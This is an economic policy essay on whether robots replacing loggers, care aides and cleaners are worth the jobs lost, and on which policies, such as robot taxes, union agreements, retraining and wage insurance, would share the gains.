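Disability claims can rise even if people's health hasn't worsened. A warehouse worker with a damaged knee may keep working as long as the employer tolerates a slower pace. After a layoff, the same knee can make it impossible to find another physical job, and the worker may then qualify for benefits. Few recipients in the United States ever return to work, so a temporary drop in demand for their labour can lead them to leave the workforce permanently.

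Gihleb and colleagues found no significant effect of robots on mental strain at work, job satisfaction or life satisfaction in Germany. They think the results differ from those in the United States because robots caused few layoffs in Germany. This is plausible, but the German survey doesn't measure drug deaths, and Germany had no opioid epidemic on the American scale. The sample also leaves out young people who never got a factory job. Abeliansky and Beulmann used similar data on German workers but a different method, and found that robots harmed mental health.

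### Who gets the safety and who pays for it

Work injury statistics cover only people who have jobs. If a robot takes over spray painting, a painter who moves to quality control breathes fewer fumes, and the improvement appears in the factory's records. A painter who is laid off also stops breathing the fumes but loses income, and any later fatal overdose or heart attack appears in the town's death statistics. An employer that looks only at its own injury rate would see a success in both cases.

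Whether a displaced worker ends up safer depends largely on how dangerous the old job was. Take a 50-year-old welder who would otherwise have a 300 in 100,000 chance of dying in a given year. Sullivan and von Wachter's estimates imply that a layoff adds 150 to 300 deaths per 100,000 in the first year, and still adds 30 to 45 a year two decades later if the baseline stays the same. The welder's old job carried a risk of about 7 deaths per 100,000 a year. Even if a robot eliminated that risk, the welder would be worse off after a layoff unless he quickly found a comparable job. The comparison is much closer for a logger, who gives up a yearly risk of 110 per 100,000.

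How employers reduce jobs matters at least as much. When a factory stops replacing welders who retire, nobody is laid off, and the young people who would have taken those jobs avoid the burns and fumes but also miss out on the pay. Dangerous occupations with many older workers are therefore where safety is easiest to improve without much harm to health, provided robots arrive no faster than people retire.

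## How can the benefits be weighed against lost jobs?

Replacing 1,000 US loggers with robots would prevent about one death a year. By official valuations, the lives saved would outweigh the loggers' lost pay after roughly 5 to 12 years. For 1,000 home care aides, the lives saved would never outweigh the lost pay, because aides rarely die at work. Some people reject adding up gains and losses in money, and instead give priority to the worst off or base their judgement on rights. Robot makers often argue that a robot in a vacant post takes nobody's job. The evidence on lost pay comes from layoffs in general, not from household robots.

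### Could the winners compensate the losers?

Economists usually start with the compensation test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off.

Amazon's leaked automation plan would probably pass a test of whether the savings could cover workers' losses. The company expected to save $12.6 billion over three years while avoiding 160,000 hires, or about $79,000 per job. If losing such a job costs a worker $40,000 (an estimate explained below), Amazon could pay that amount to everyone it didn't hire and keep almost half the savings, before subtracting the cost of the robots. But nobody can identify those people, and passing the test doesn't oblige Amazon to pay them.

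Governments rarely make up for lost wages. In their study of Chinese imports, Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that an extra $1,000 of imports per worker reduced wage income in an area by about $549 a year per working-age adult. Government transfers rose by only about $58 per resident, which covers less than a fifth of the loss. Amartya Sen objected that the compensation test is redundant if the winners do pay the losers, since then nobody loses, and unconvincing if they don't.

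Hicks defended the compensation test by arguing that if a society adopts every change that passes it, nearly everyone will be better off in the long run. This argument is less convincing for a cleaner who loses work first to robot vacuums and then to humanoid robots than for someone who loses from one change and gains from the next.

The test also measures gains by what people would pay, which favours the rich. A wealthy household might pay $499 a month to avoid doing laundry, while a disabled person living on $1,000 a month couldn't, even if they needed the robot much more.

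### What a lost job costs

Workers who lose a long-held job in a mass layoff often earn less for decades. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) used US Social Security records to follow men aged 50 or younger who had spent at least three years at a company with 50 or more employees. They counted a man as displaced if he left while the company was shrinking by at least 30 percent, and compared his later earnings with those of similar men who stayed.

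| Earnings loss | Laid off in an expansion | Laid off in a recession |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First year | 25% | 39% |
| 10 to 20 years later | about 10% | 15–20% |

They then added up the losses over 20 years, discounting later losses by 5 percent a year. Men lost an average of 1.4 years of pay if national unemployment was below 6 percent when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent.

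These are serious cases, and Davis and von Wachter note that many job losses, perhaps most, cause little hardship. But workers replaced by robots may fare worse than the average displaced worker. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) attribute 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. New jobs in a worker's old occupation require new skills, and people who lack them move to lower-paid occupations that still use the skills they have.

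Low-paid workers also lose a lot of income when they lose their jobs. In *How Replaceable Is a Low-Wage Job?*, Rose and Shem-Tov studied full-time workers earning $15 an hour or less who lost their jobs when their company shrank. Six years later, these workers earned 13 percent less than they otherwise would have, and their total loss exceeded $40,000. Most of the long-run loss came from working less, not from lower hourly pay. In Rose and Shem-Tov's model, having such a job instead of being unemployed is worth about $20,000 to the worker, which is arguably a better measure than lost earnings of the compensation they would need.

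Survey results look more encouraging. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026) reports that 66.1 percent of people who had lost a job since the start of 2023, after at least three years in it, were working again. In the bureau's previous survey, 62 percent of those who moved from one full-time job to another earned at least as much as before. Multiplying the two figures suggests that at most about four in ten displaced workers had a full-time job that paid as well as the old one. The earnings comparison also leaves out raises they would have received if they had stayed.

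### A balance sheet for 1,000 loggers

Logging is one of the strongest cases for replacing people on safety grounds. At the 2024 rate of 110.4 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers, about 1.1 of every 1,000 full-time loggers would be expected to die on the job each year.

The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) values preventing a death at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $13.7 million for 2024. This figure adds up what many people would pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, and isn't the price of a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to avoid one expected death.

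Loggers earned a median of $49,660 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Logging Workers*. The calculation is then:

1. The deaths avoided are worth 1.104 × $14.2 million, or $15.7 million a year.
2. The lost pay is 1,000 × $49,660 × 1.4, or about $70 million, if unemployment is low. At 2.8 years of pay, it is $139 million.
3. Dividing the lost pay by the yearly benefit gives 4.4 years in the first case and 8.9 in the second.

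This comparison discounts the losses but not the gains. Also discounting the avoided deaths by 5 percent a year lengthens the two periods to about 5 and 12 years. Each of the other rows below keeps this discounting and changes one other assumption.

| Assumption | Years to balance, low unemployment | Years to balance, high unemployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robots prevent every death | 5 | 12 |
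| Robots prevent half the deaths | 12 | 45 |
| Layoffs raise the loggers' own death rate | 13 | 32 |
| Robots replace only chainsaw fallers | 2 | 3 |

The row on layoffs uses Sullivan and von Wachter's mortality estimates and assumes that loggers normally die at a rate of 300 per 100,000 a year. A mass layoff would then cause about two extra deaths among the 1,000 loggers in the first year, more than the robots would prevent. The row on fallers assumes that people who cut down trees with chainsaws have three times the average risk. That number is invented, but a higher risk is plausible because they have no cab to protect them. If their risk is that high, replacing them first would save the most lives per job lost, and they are only 4,300 of the 40,400 loggers.

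Davis and von Wachter's estimates may not fit loggers well. Thirty percent of loggers are self-employed, and many of the rest presumably work for companies with fewer than 50 employees. A self-employed logger may also owe money on a harvesting machine that nobody wants to buy. Loggers often live in isolated areas with few other employers, which would increase their losses.

Another problem is that loggers chose the job. If they valued risk as the Department of Transportation does, they would want about $15,700 a year in extra pay to accept the danger, but they earn slightly less than the median US worker ($50,980). Perhaps they worry less about the danger or enjoy working outdoors. But if they are loggers because they have no better option, losing the job takes away their best one.

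The people whose lives the robots save also overlap less over time with those who lose their jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 5,000 openings for loggers a year, or about one for every eight jobs, all to replace people who leave. After a decade, most of the deaths avoided would be among people who would have become loggers after the robots arrived. Because of this turnover, a company could bring in robots over several years with few layoffs, which would avoid most of the $70 million loss.

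The balance sheet also leaves out:

- **The savings.** If the robots cost 10 percent less than the loggers' wages, timber companies and their customers gain another $5 million a year.
- **Nonfatal injuries**, which would strengthen the case for robots.
- **Families and neighbours.** Davis and von Wachter cite evidence that displaced workers' children do worse in education, and local shops lose customers.
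- **New jobs** repairing and supervising the machines, some of them dangerous.

### The same sum for home care aides

Aides have at most about 0.6 fatal injuries per 100,000 jobs a year. Older counts also suggest a low risk. *Fatal occupational injuries and illnesses among nursing, psychiatric, and home health aides* lists 9 to 25 deaths a year from 1995 to 2004.

Replacing 1,000 aides would therefore avoid 0.006 deaths a year, a benefit worth about $85,000. At Rose and Shem-Tov's $40,000 per worker, the aides would lose $40 million in earnings. The benefit would take about 470 years to equal that loss without discounting, and would never equal it with discounting, because $85,000 a year forever is worth only $1.7 million today.

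Injuries matter more than deaths here. Alliance Daily's *Injury Rates Are Rising in Home Care* (2025) reports that injury rates among home care workers often exceed those in hospitals and nursing facilities. Suppose the 1,000 aides have 100 injuries a year, each costing $23,000, the figure used in the US factory study. Preventing all of them would be worth $2.3 million a year and make up for the lost earnings in 17 years, or about 40 with discounting.

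However, most of the benefit of a care robot would go to the client, and neither sum includes that share. Suppose that for each aide replaced, robots also provide ten hours a week of help that clients were going without. At the median aide's wage of $16.78 an hour, that help is worth about $8,700 a year, and the benefits would equal the losses after about five years. If clients only exchange an aide for a robot, they could gain nothing, and those who lose the aide's company could be worse off. Whether the benefits outweigh the lost aide jobs therefore depends mostly on how much help clients currently go without.

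### Priority to the worst off

Many philosophers, most famously Derek Parfit, have argued that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. One way to apply this to money is to multiply each person's gain or loss by a weight:

$$w = \left(\frac{y_0}{y}\right)^{1.3}$$

Here *y* is the person's income and *y*<sub>0</sub> is a reference income. The UK Treasury's guidance on public spending uses 1.3 as the exponent. If the reference is the median aide's annual pay of $34,900, an aide earning that amount has a weight of 1.

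Suppose a household robot is worth $10,000 a year to its user and costs an aide $4,000 a year in lost hours. The robot passes the compensation test whoever the user is, but the weighted gain varies greatly from user to user.

| User | Income | Weight | Weighted gain | Aide's loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wealthy household | $200,000 | 0.1 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Disabled person on basic benefits | $12,000 | 4 | $40,000 | $4,000 |

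Giving priority to the worst off counts against robots for the rich and in favour of robots for poor disabled people, even when the same aide loses the same hours. Comparing incomes alone probably understates the case for the latter, since disabled people often have extra costs. But an aide without savings or a right to stay in the country may be worse off than her pay suggests, and worse off than some of her clients.

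Disabled people and aides have already clashed over who should bear the cost of better care jobs. In 2013, the US Department of Labor extended minimum wage and overtime protection to most home care aides. Unions and ADAPT, a disability rights group, were both defending people with very little money, but they disagreed about the rule. Unions welcomed it, while ADAPT protested because it feared that states would cap each attendant's hours instead of paying overtime, leaving disabled people with less help or help from strangers.

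### Rights to independent living and to work

Disability advocates often reject this kind of weighing because they regard independent living as a right. Article 19 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, requires governments to let disabled people choose where and with whom they live, and to give them access to support at home, including personal assistance. Article 20 commits governments to making assistive technology easier to get at an affordable cost. The UN committee that monitors the convention defines personal assistance as human support that the user directs, so a government can't fulfil its Article 19 duty with robots alone.

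Workers can also claim a right to work under international law. It covers things like freely chosen work, fair conditions and help in finding a job, but it doesn't protect a particular job. The UN committee responsible for economic and social rights has said it is not an "absolute and unconditional right to obtain employment". The United States has signed but not ratified the treaties behind both claims, so they carry little weight in US courts.

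The two rights conflict less than they seem to. A disabled woman who uses a robot to eat takes away nothing her attendant had a right to keep, though the attendant may still be owed notice, unpaid wages and help from the state. Unions tend to ask for a share of the benefits. In 2026, the United Auto Workers warned that AI robots threaten car workers' jobs and demanded a share for its members, according to Carscoops' *The UAW Says AI Robots Are Coming For Auto Jobs* (2026).

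Rights give less guidance when money is short. With $50,000, a public programme could buy one person a wheelchair-mounted robotic arm or pay an aide to visit for about 11 hours a week for five years. Either would support independent living. The independent living movement usually answers that the disabled person should choose, but this doesn't determine how large the budget should be.

### Does a robot that fills a vacancy displace anyone?

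Robot makers like the shortage argument because it avoids the conflict between the benefits and lost jobs. If no aide was available, a robot can't have taken an aide's job. Koch makes a version of this argument in claiming that many of Tau's customers had no cleaner.

ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes one such household. Brenda and Brian Marquis of Durham, New Hampshire, are both disabled and could not recruit enough home care. A university laboratory lent them a Stretch robot. It prompts Brian, who has dementia, to exercise, eat and drink, and no aide lost those tasks to it.

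The standard reply is that a shortage depends on the wage. The ABC News article attributes the US shortage of aides to low wages, high turnover and demanding workloads. PHI's *Direct Care Workers in the United States* (2025) projects 9.7 million openings in direct care, but that figure includes jobs that current workers will leave. Among home care aides, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 765,800 openings a year, of which only about 74,000 come from growth. The rest, more than 90 percent, are jobs that workers leave. PHI therefore calls for better jobs, and many of the openings it projects would disappear if fewer aides quit.

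A robot can therefore hurt aides without replacing any of them. Suppose clients in a town need 100 hours of care, and aides offer 85 hours at $17 an hour. To fill the other 15 hours, agencies would have to pay $20 an hour, assuming the hours aides offer rise by the same percentage as pay. If a robot does those 15 hours instead, agencies no longer need to raise pay, and the existing aides miss out on an extra $3 for each of their 85 hours, or $255 in total.

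The example also shows why shortages make robots attractive. Filling the gap with people would raise the total wage bill from $1,445 to $2,000, because every aide would get the higher wage. Each of the 15 extra hours would therefore cost the agency $37, so it might prefer a robot that costs $30 an hour, even though its aides earn $17.

But it's unclear whether the raise would have come. Public programmes pay for much of US home care, and agencies can't raise wages far above what those programmes reimburse. If legislators would have left the 15 hours unfilled for years, the robot helps clients and the aides lose little. A raise would have been more likely where agencies compete for staff and clients pay privately.

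Higher pay can't fix a nationwide shortage of workers. If Japanese nursing homes raised wages enough to hire 570,000 more care workers, most of them would leave other jobs, and some of the vacancies would move to shops and factories. A labour shortage is therefore a more convincing argument for care robots in Japan than in a place where many people are unemployed or would return to care work for better pay.

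A genuine vacancy doesn't justify a robot indefinitely. A nursing home that buys one because it can't find staff will still own it when a recession brings many more job applicants.

### What the disagreements are about

Some of the disputes are about facts that researchers could settle, such as how fast robots will spread. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that shipments of humanoids quadrupled in 2026 but that most are still in labs and showrooms. If robots spread slowly, turnover can absorb most of the job losses. Robot makers who forecast rapid adoption to investors therefore weaken their own assurances to workers.

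People also disagree about the size of the care shortage. Disability advocates point to the many people waiting for care, while unions argue that vacant posts would fill at a decent wage. A trial could test this by raising aides' pay in some areas, lending robots to clients in others, and comparing the hours of help that clients receive.

Economists who favour automation often assume that displaced workers find comparable jobs, and the survey figures partly support this assumption. Davis and von Wachter found much worse outcomes, but they studied men with long careers at larger companies. Nobody has good data on self-employed cleaners, and neither kind of study counts losing a few clients as displacement.

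People who agreed on all of this could still disagree about values. Suppose a programme gives robots to 100 poor disabled people, each of whom gains $2,000 in value, while five aides lose $40,000 each. Gains and losses both total $200,000, so an economist applying the compensation test would be indifferent. With the weights above, the gains count four times as much, and the programme looks excellent. A union could answer that nobody should lose more than a year's pay to give other people much smaller gains. A disability advocate might first want to know whether the 100 people had asked for robots or for more hours with the five aides.

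## Which policies would share the gains and protect workers?

Economists who see a case for taxing robots mostly suggest rates between 1 and 7 percent, and the proposals in two of the main studies phase the tax out within a few decades. The best-known "robot tax", in South Korea, was only a cut to a tax credit. The firmest protections are those unions have won for dockworkers and hotel housekeepers, but people who clean private homes seldom have a union. The evidence is stronger for wage insurance and industry-specific training than for general retraining. None of this evidence comes from workers displaced by household robots.

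### Why standard theory leaves machines untaxed

In 1971, the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that a government should tax what people earn and consume but not the inputs that firms use, even though taxes on earnings and consumption also do some damage.

Suppose a hotel can have a floor cleaned by a robot for $18 or by a person for $20. A 15 percent robot tax raises the robot's price to $20.70, so the hotel hires the person, and the job uses $2 more in resources than necessary. Without the tax, the hotel saves $2, and the government can tax part of that saving as income and give it to the cleaner.

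The theorem assumes that the government can tax each kind of worker differently. In practice, income tax treats a welder and a physiotherapist the same if they earn the same, so the government may have no good way to direct money to the welder.

The theorem also covers only inputs to production. A robot that a family buys for itself is a consumer product, and can be taxed like a television. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) similarly oppose taxing robots that businesses own but support taxing robot services sold to final users. (Korinek is an unpaid adviser to Anthropic.) Under their rule, a government would tax a cleaning visit by Tau's robots but not the robots themselves. A tax on consumer robots would also fall on disabled people who use them to eat, unless it exempted them, as many sales taxes exempt medical equipment.

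### Reasons for a small or temporary tax

*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2017) models an economy with routine workers, whom robots replace, and non-routine workers, whom robots make more productive. The government wants to help the routine workers but can only see people's incomes. If it gave generous support to anyone earning $34,900, the full-time pay of a median home care aide, an engineer who makes $70 an hour could qualify by working about ten hours a week. This limits how generous the support can be. A robot tax narrows the wage gap, so the engineer would have to work longer to qualify and the government can offer routine workers more. However, the tax also makes firms produce less than they could.

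The tax is temporary because older routine workers can't change occupation, while young people still can. If the government promised to protect routine jobs forever, more young people would choose them. The plan is hard to stick to, though, because every later government would find some workers already stuck in routine jobs and would be tempted to renew the tax.

Costinot and Werning (2023), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, use a similar argument but make fewer assumptions about how robots and workers interact. They mainly need estimates of how robots change wages at each level of the income distribution, which they take from Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of US factories. Their tax rates therefore depend heavily on the car industry, as that study's results do.

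*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) gives a reason to tax robots even if the government doesn't care about inequality. A laid-off worker may need years to find a comparable job and can't easily borrow in the meantime. A firm might discount next year's savings from a robot at 5 percent, while the worker pays 25 percent on a credit card. The firm ignores that the worker needs money most in the first few years, so it automates too quickly.

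| Study | Suggested tax on robots | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | 5.1% from 2018, 2.2% from 2028, 0.6% from 2038 | Zero once the first generation retires |
| Costinot and Werning | 1% to 3.7% | May fall as robots spread |
| Beraja and Zorzi | About 5%, rising to 7% over a decade | About zero by year 25 |

The range for Costinot and Werning comes from *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022), MIT's account of the published study. Their April 2022 draft gave 3.78 to 6.42 percent. The rates also depend on which other taxes a government can use. In a 2019 draft, Guerreiro and colleagues found that the robot tax could reach 30 percent if a government had only a crude income tax.

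Beraja and Zorzi also calculate that workers whose jobs firms automate would gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent more consumption, while other workers would lose 0.19 percent and new generations 0.08 percent. The government could give displaced workers the same benefit with wage supplements worth about $20,000 each, but this would cost far more than the US has budgeted for such programmes.

These results come from models, and other models give different results. In *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, workers do best if the government lowers taxes on capital while automation spreads, but they gain only 0.7 percent, compared with 21.6 percent for entrepreneurs.

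A tax this small would hardly affect household robots. A 5 percent tax on NEO's $499 subscription would add about $1.30 to the $34 cost of an hour of human-equivalent work in the earlier example. A price decline of 3 percent a year would offset the tax in about 20 months, and a decline of 17 percent a year, which one forecast for humanoids implies, would offset it in about three months.

Another argument for taxing robots, made by Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates since 2017, is that the revenue would replace the income tax that displaced workers no longer pay. Guerreiro and colleagues reply that no replacement is needed, because automation raises output and total tax revenue in their model. Korinek and Lockwood are less confident that revenue will rise, because about three quarters of US federal revenue comes from labour, while capital owners may receive most of the gains from AI.

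### Tax rules that favour machines

The US taxes labour more heavily than machines. Brookings' *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020) reports estimates by Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo that put the effective tax rate at more than 28.5 percent for labour and about 5 percent for equipment and software. Suppose a task costs $19 before tax when a person does it and $20 when a robot does it. If the rates work like surcharges, the person costs the firm about $24.40 and the robot $21, so the firm chooses the robot even though the robot uses more resources.

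The summary gives ideal tax rates of 9 percent for labour and 22 percent for capital, and estimates that removing the tax bias would raise employment by 6.5 percent. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo lowered the employment estimate to 4.02 percent in the published version. Owners of businesses with a lot of equipment would bear most of the cost. Congress has since moved in the opposite direction with the July 2025 budget law, which permanently allows businesses to deduct the full price of new equipment in the first year.

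The bias matters for a hotel or cleaning company thinking of buying robots, but much less for homes. A family can't deduct the price of a NEO from its taxable income, and many families pay their cleaner in cash without any payroll tax.

### What happened in South Korea

South Korea has come closest to testing a robot tax. In 2017, its government decided to shrink a tax credit for companies that bought equipment to raise productivity, starting in 2018. Sources disagree on the size of the cut. ITIF (2026) says the credit for large firms fell from 7 to 3 percent, but the Korea Times' *Don’t tax the robot* (2025) says it fell from 3 to 1 percent for large firms and from 5 to 3 percent for mid-sized ones, while small firms kept 7 percent. The second account fits better with the rates of 3 to 7 percent that Yoon reported for the existing policy in *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'*.

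Holtmann, Braun and colleagues (2025) compared robot installations in South Korean industries with those in the same industries in Japan. Installations fell by 28 percent relative to Japan. The drop is surprisingly large, since losing 2 points of tax credit makes a robot only about 2 percent more expensive. Some firms may have bought robots early to beat the deadline, and an investment slump in South Korean electronics or car factories would also show up as a fall relative to Japan.

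The effect on jobs is less clear. The study's abstract reports that affected firms increased employment. ITIF, which opposes robot taxes, describes the average effect as statistically insignificant, with a shift from robots to workers only at firms that had no trouble raising money. Firms short of money invested less. Firms that bought robots bore the cost directly, and small firms bore little of it.

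### Where the proposals stand

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists tax options for every level of US government. Some would have employers pay a robot tax, a layoff tax or a surcharge for displaced workers. Only three of the 34 options name robots or robotaxis, and most recent bills concentrate on software and data centres.

| Proposal | Who would pay | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bill Gates's tax on robots and AI tokens | Businesses that automate | Public call, August 2026 |
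| Tax on AI tokens to fund jobs | AI companies and their customers | Bill, September 2026 |
| Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | The largest technology companies | Bill, September 2026 |
| Senator Bernie Sanders's excise tax on automating technology | Businesses that automate | Recommendation in a report |

None of these has become law. A tax on tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes, would mostly miss a robot that runs its own model on board. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the tax revenue would pay for work in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. That could help displaced cleaners, some of whom already do similar work. *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly's Labor-Focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (Bramwell, 2026) describes a fund that would pay for worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits, which self-employed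 cleaners often can't claim. The Tax Foundation, a think tank critical of such taxes, notes that Sanders would also stop businesses from deducting the full cost of equipment at once.

Bill Gates, who wants to tax robots, argues that "the tax system nudges you toward replacing people with machines" (Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*). Ramzanali cites an advocacy group's poll in which 69 percent of working-class voters wanted to tax large corporations that replace workers with AI.

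Defining a robot tax is harder than supporting one. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asked, "What counts as one robot?" A tax per machine would charge the same for a robot vacuum as for a welding arm. A tax on a robot's value would encourage manufacturers to sell the body cheaply and charge separately for the software.

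The European Union considered a robot tax and rejected it. Nevada taxes rides in autonomous vehicles at 3 percent, the same rate as rides with human drivers, so the tax raises money without favouring either.

A layoff tax would not require a definition of a robot, but it would not cover the warehouse jobs that Amazon never creates or the hours that a cleaner loses when a client buys a humanoid robot. The government would also have to establish why people lost their jobs. New York has asked employers since 2025 whether automation contributed to a mass layoff, and in the first year almost none said it had.

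### Bargaining over robots

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts won some of the strongest protection in any industry. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, struck for three days in October 2024, and members ratified a six-year contract in February 2025. It bans fully automated port equipment, requires new union jobs when ports add semi-automated cranes, and raises wages by about 62 percent. Port employers and their customers bear the cost. The contract also hurts people who might have worked at ports that would have grown faster with automation, though nobody knows how many there are.

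Without the ban, the union's large wage rise could have led to job losses among its members, because higher wages give employers a stronger reason to automate, as the evidence on minimum wages and robots in US factories suggests.

In January 2026, Hyundai presented plans to use Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, starting at its plant in Georgia in 2028. Hyundai's South Korean union responded that not one such robot would enter a workplace without its agreement. This is a bargaining position, not a contract, and the union has no say over the Georgia plant. ITIF's *Hyundai Motor’s Humanoid Robot Debate and Korea’s Real AI Challenge* (2026) argues that slower adoption does not save jobs in the long run, because investment moves to places where firms can raise productivity faster. This argument is serious for car factories but much weaker for cleaning and care, which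 have to be done on site.

The most relevant agreements cover hotel housekeepers in Las Vegas. The Culinary Workers Union's 2023 contracts with the big casino companies require advance notice of new technology and training for the jobs it creates. Workers who lose their jobs to technology get $2,000 for each year of service. A housekeeper with ten years' service would receive $20,000, about half of what Rose and Shem-Tov found low-paid workers lose in the six years after a layoff. Because the casinos pay this money, they have a reason to reduce jobs through turnover instead of layoffs.

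There seems to be no similar agreement on robots in home care. One would be easiest to negotiate in states such as California and Washington, where unions already bargain over the pay of aides funded by Medicaid. The unions could ask that an aide keep the same hours when a client gets a robot.

Strong unions also seem to have limited displacement in German factories, but the young people whom those factories stopped hiring had no vote.

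### What Convention 189 does and doesn't cover

The ILO adopted its Domestic Workers Convention, number 189, in 2011. Countries that ratify it must ensure that domestic workers get at least 24 consecutive hours of rest a week, are covered by any minimum wage, and are told the terms of their employment, including any notice period. They must also protect these workers' right to form unions and bargain collectively. Domestic workers' social security must be no worse than other workers', although governments can introduce it gradually.

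About 40 countries have ratified it, including Brazil, Germany, Italy, the Philippines and South Africa. The United States and the Gulf states have not.

The convention doesn't mention automation, and it sets no minimum notice period or severance pay. It applies to people in an employment relationship, so a self-employed cleaner with ten clients may fall outside it. A non-binding recommendation that accompanies the convention says that live-in workers should get reasonable notice and time off to look for a new job and home. Neither text lets a migrant stay in the country after the job ends.

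The best test of employers' frequent warning that such protections will destroy jobs comes from South Africa, which introduced a minimum wage for domestic workers in 2002. Taryn Dinkelman and Vimal Ranchhod found that wages rose by about 20 percent within 16 months, even though the government barely enforced the law, and that employment did not fall significantly. The households that employed these workers paid the higher wages, but they had no humanoid robot to buy instead, so the result may not hold once robots are cheap.

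National and local rules can give domestic workers stronger protection. Italy has a national collective agreement that sets their minimum pay and notice periods. Philadelphia requires two weeks' notice of termination for most domestic workers and four weeks for those who live in. Notice would help a cleaner whose client buys a robot and stops employing her, but not one whose client keeps her on for half the hours.

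### Paying for robots where people need them

Governments can also influence which robots spread first, and Japan does this more than any other country. Besides the subsidies for nursing homes, its public long-term care insurance lets older people at home rent equipment such as lifts and powered walkers, usually for a tenth of the cost. Since 2024, the insurance has also paid nursing homes a bonus for using care technology and documenting the results. The bonus is up to about 1,000 yen a month per resident, or about 960,000 yen a year for a home with 80 residents. Taxes and compulsory insurance premiums pay for most of this.

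The nursing-home studies suggest that homes that adopted robots employed more staff, mostly on insecure contracts, but Japan has begun to relax its staffing rules. Some private care homes that use monitoring technology can now operate with 0.9 care staff for every three residents instead of one, provided they show that neither care nor working conditions suffer. If the worker shortage eases, this rule would let homes use robots to cut jobs.

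In the United States, Medicare could fund larger studies of robotic arms, which private insurers mostly refuse to cover for lack of evidence. Under its "coverage with evidence development" scheme, Medicare pays for a promising treatment on condition that patients take part in a study, as it did with heart valves inserted through a catheter. Buying arms for 400 people at $50,000 each would cost taxpayers $20 million and allow a trial about as large as the biggest one for PARO, the robotic seal.

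Such a trial should count attendants' hours as well as the tasks users complete, because disabled people fear that a robot will become a reason to cut their hours of care. Rules against this are rare. In England, regulations under the Care Act 2014 treat people as unable to do something if they need help, or if doing it alone takes them significantly longer than normal. Someone whose robot takes two minutes per bite could use that rule to argue for keeping a carer at meals, although an official might reply that the robot meets the need.

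A funder could instead promise that for, say, two years it will not reduce a person's aide hours because of a robot. If a robotic arm saves 3 of 30 weekly hours, the promise costs the funder about $2,600 a year at the median aide's wage. That is much less than the price of a $50,000 arm that goes unused because its owner fears losing hours if it is seen to work.

### Safety rules for home robots

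Safety rules influence how quickly robots enter homes, and so how much time workers have to adjust. An industrial arm can stop safely when its power is cut, but a humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto a child. The main international standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, dates from 2014, before companies sold humanoids for the home. Engineers are working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance.

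Household robots need no government approval before they go on sale in the United States. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can order a recall after people get hurt, and makers can have their robots tested against voluntary standards such as UL 3300. The EU is stricter. From January 2027, its Machinery Regulation will require an independent check when a machine's safety functions rely on software that learns and changes its own behaviour. But the regulation exempts many household appliances, which other EU rules cover, and it isn't clear whether a humanoid housekeeping robot would be exempt.

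Testing costs matter most for small manufacturers. If certification costs $2 million (an invented figure), it adds $2,000 to the price of each robot when spread over 1,000 sales, but only $20 when spread over 100,000. Early buyers would pay most of it. Nobody seems to have measured how much certification rules slow adoption. Good rules might speed it up, since many people won't let a heavy machine near their children until somebody independent has tested it.

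### Retraining, wage insurance and shorter hours

Retraining is the most popular answer to automation, but its results are mixed. David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed more than 200 evaluations of labour market programmes in 2018 and found average effects close to zero in the first year, though training did better after two or three years. The evidence is stronger for programmes that screen applicants and then train low-paid people for specific jobs in growing industries. In randomised trials reviewed by Lawrence Katz and colleagues in 2022, these programmes raised earnings by 14 to 39 percent in the year after training. Screening is part of why they work, so a 58-year-old cleaner with little schooling might not get in.

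Some of the best evidence on displaced manual workers comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme for people who lost jobs to foreign competition. Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose applications were assigned, largely by chance, to lenient or strict officials. Those accepted into the programme, mostly for retraining, earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, although the yearly gain shrank over time. Taxpayers paid for the training, and workers gave up wages while they studied.

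The same programme offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 or older. If a new job paid less than the old one, the government made up half the difference for two years, up to a total of $10,000. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people just above and below the age limit. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more in the long run, and the insurance paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments.

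Wage insurance would help a welder more than a cleaner. A full-time welder whose pay falls from $25 to $17 an hour would reach the programme's $10,000 limit in a little over a year. A cleaner whose pay falls from $17 to $15 would get about $4,200 over the two years. Low-paid workers' losses also come mostly from working less, and a self-employed cleaner who was paid in cash might be unable to prove what she earned. The programme never covered jobs lost to robots, and Congress let its authorisation lapse in 2022.

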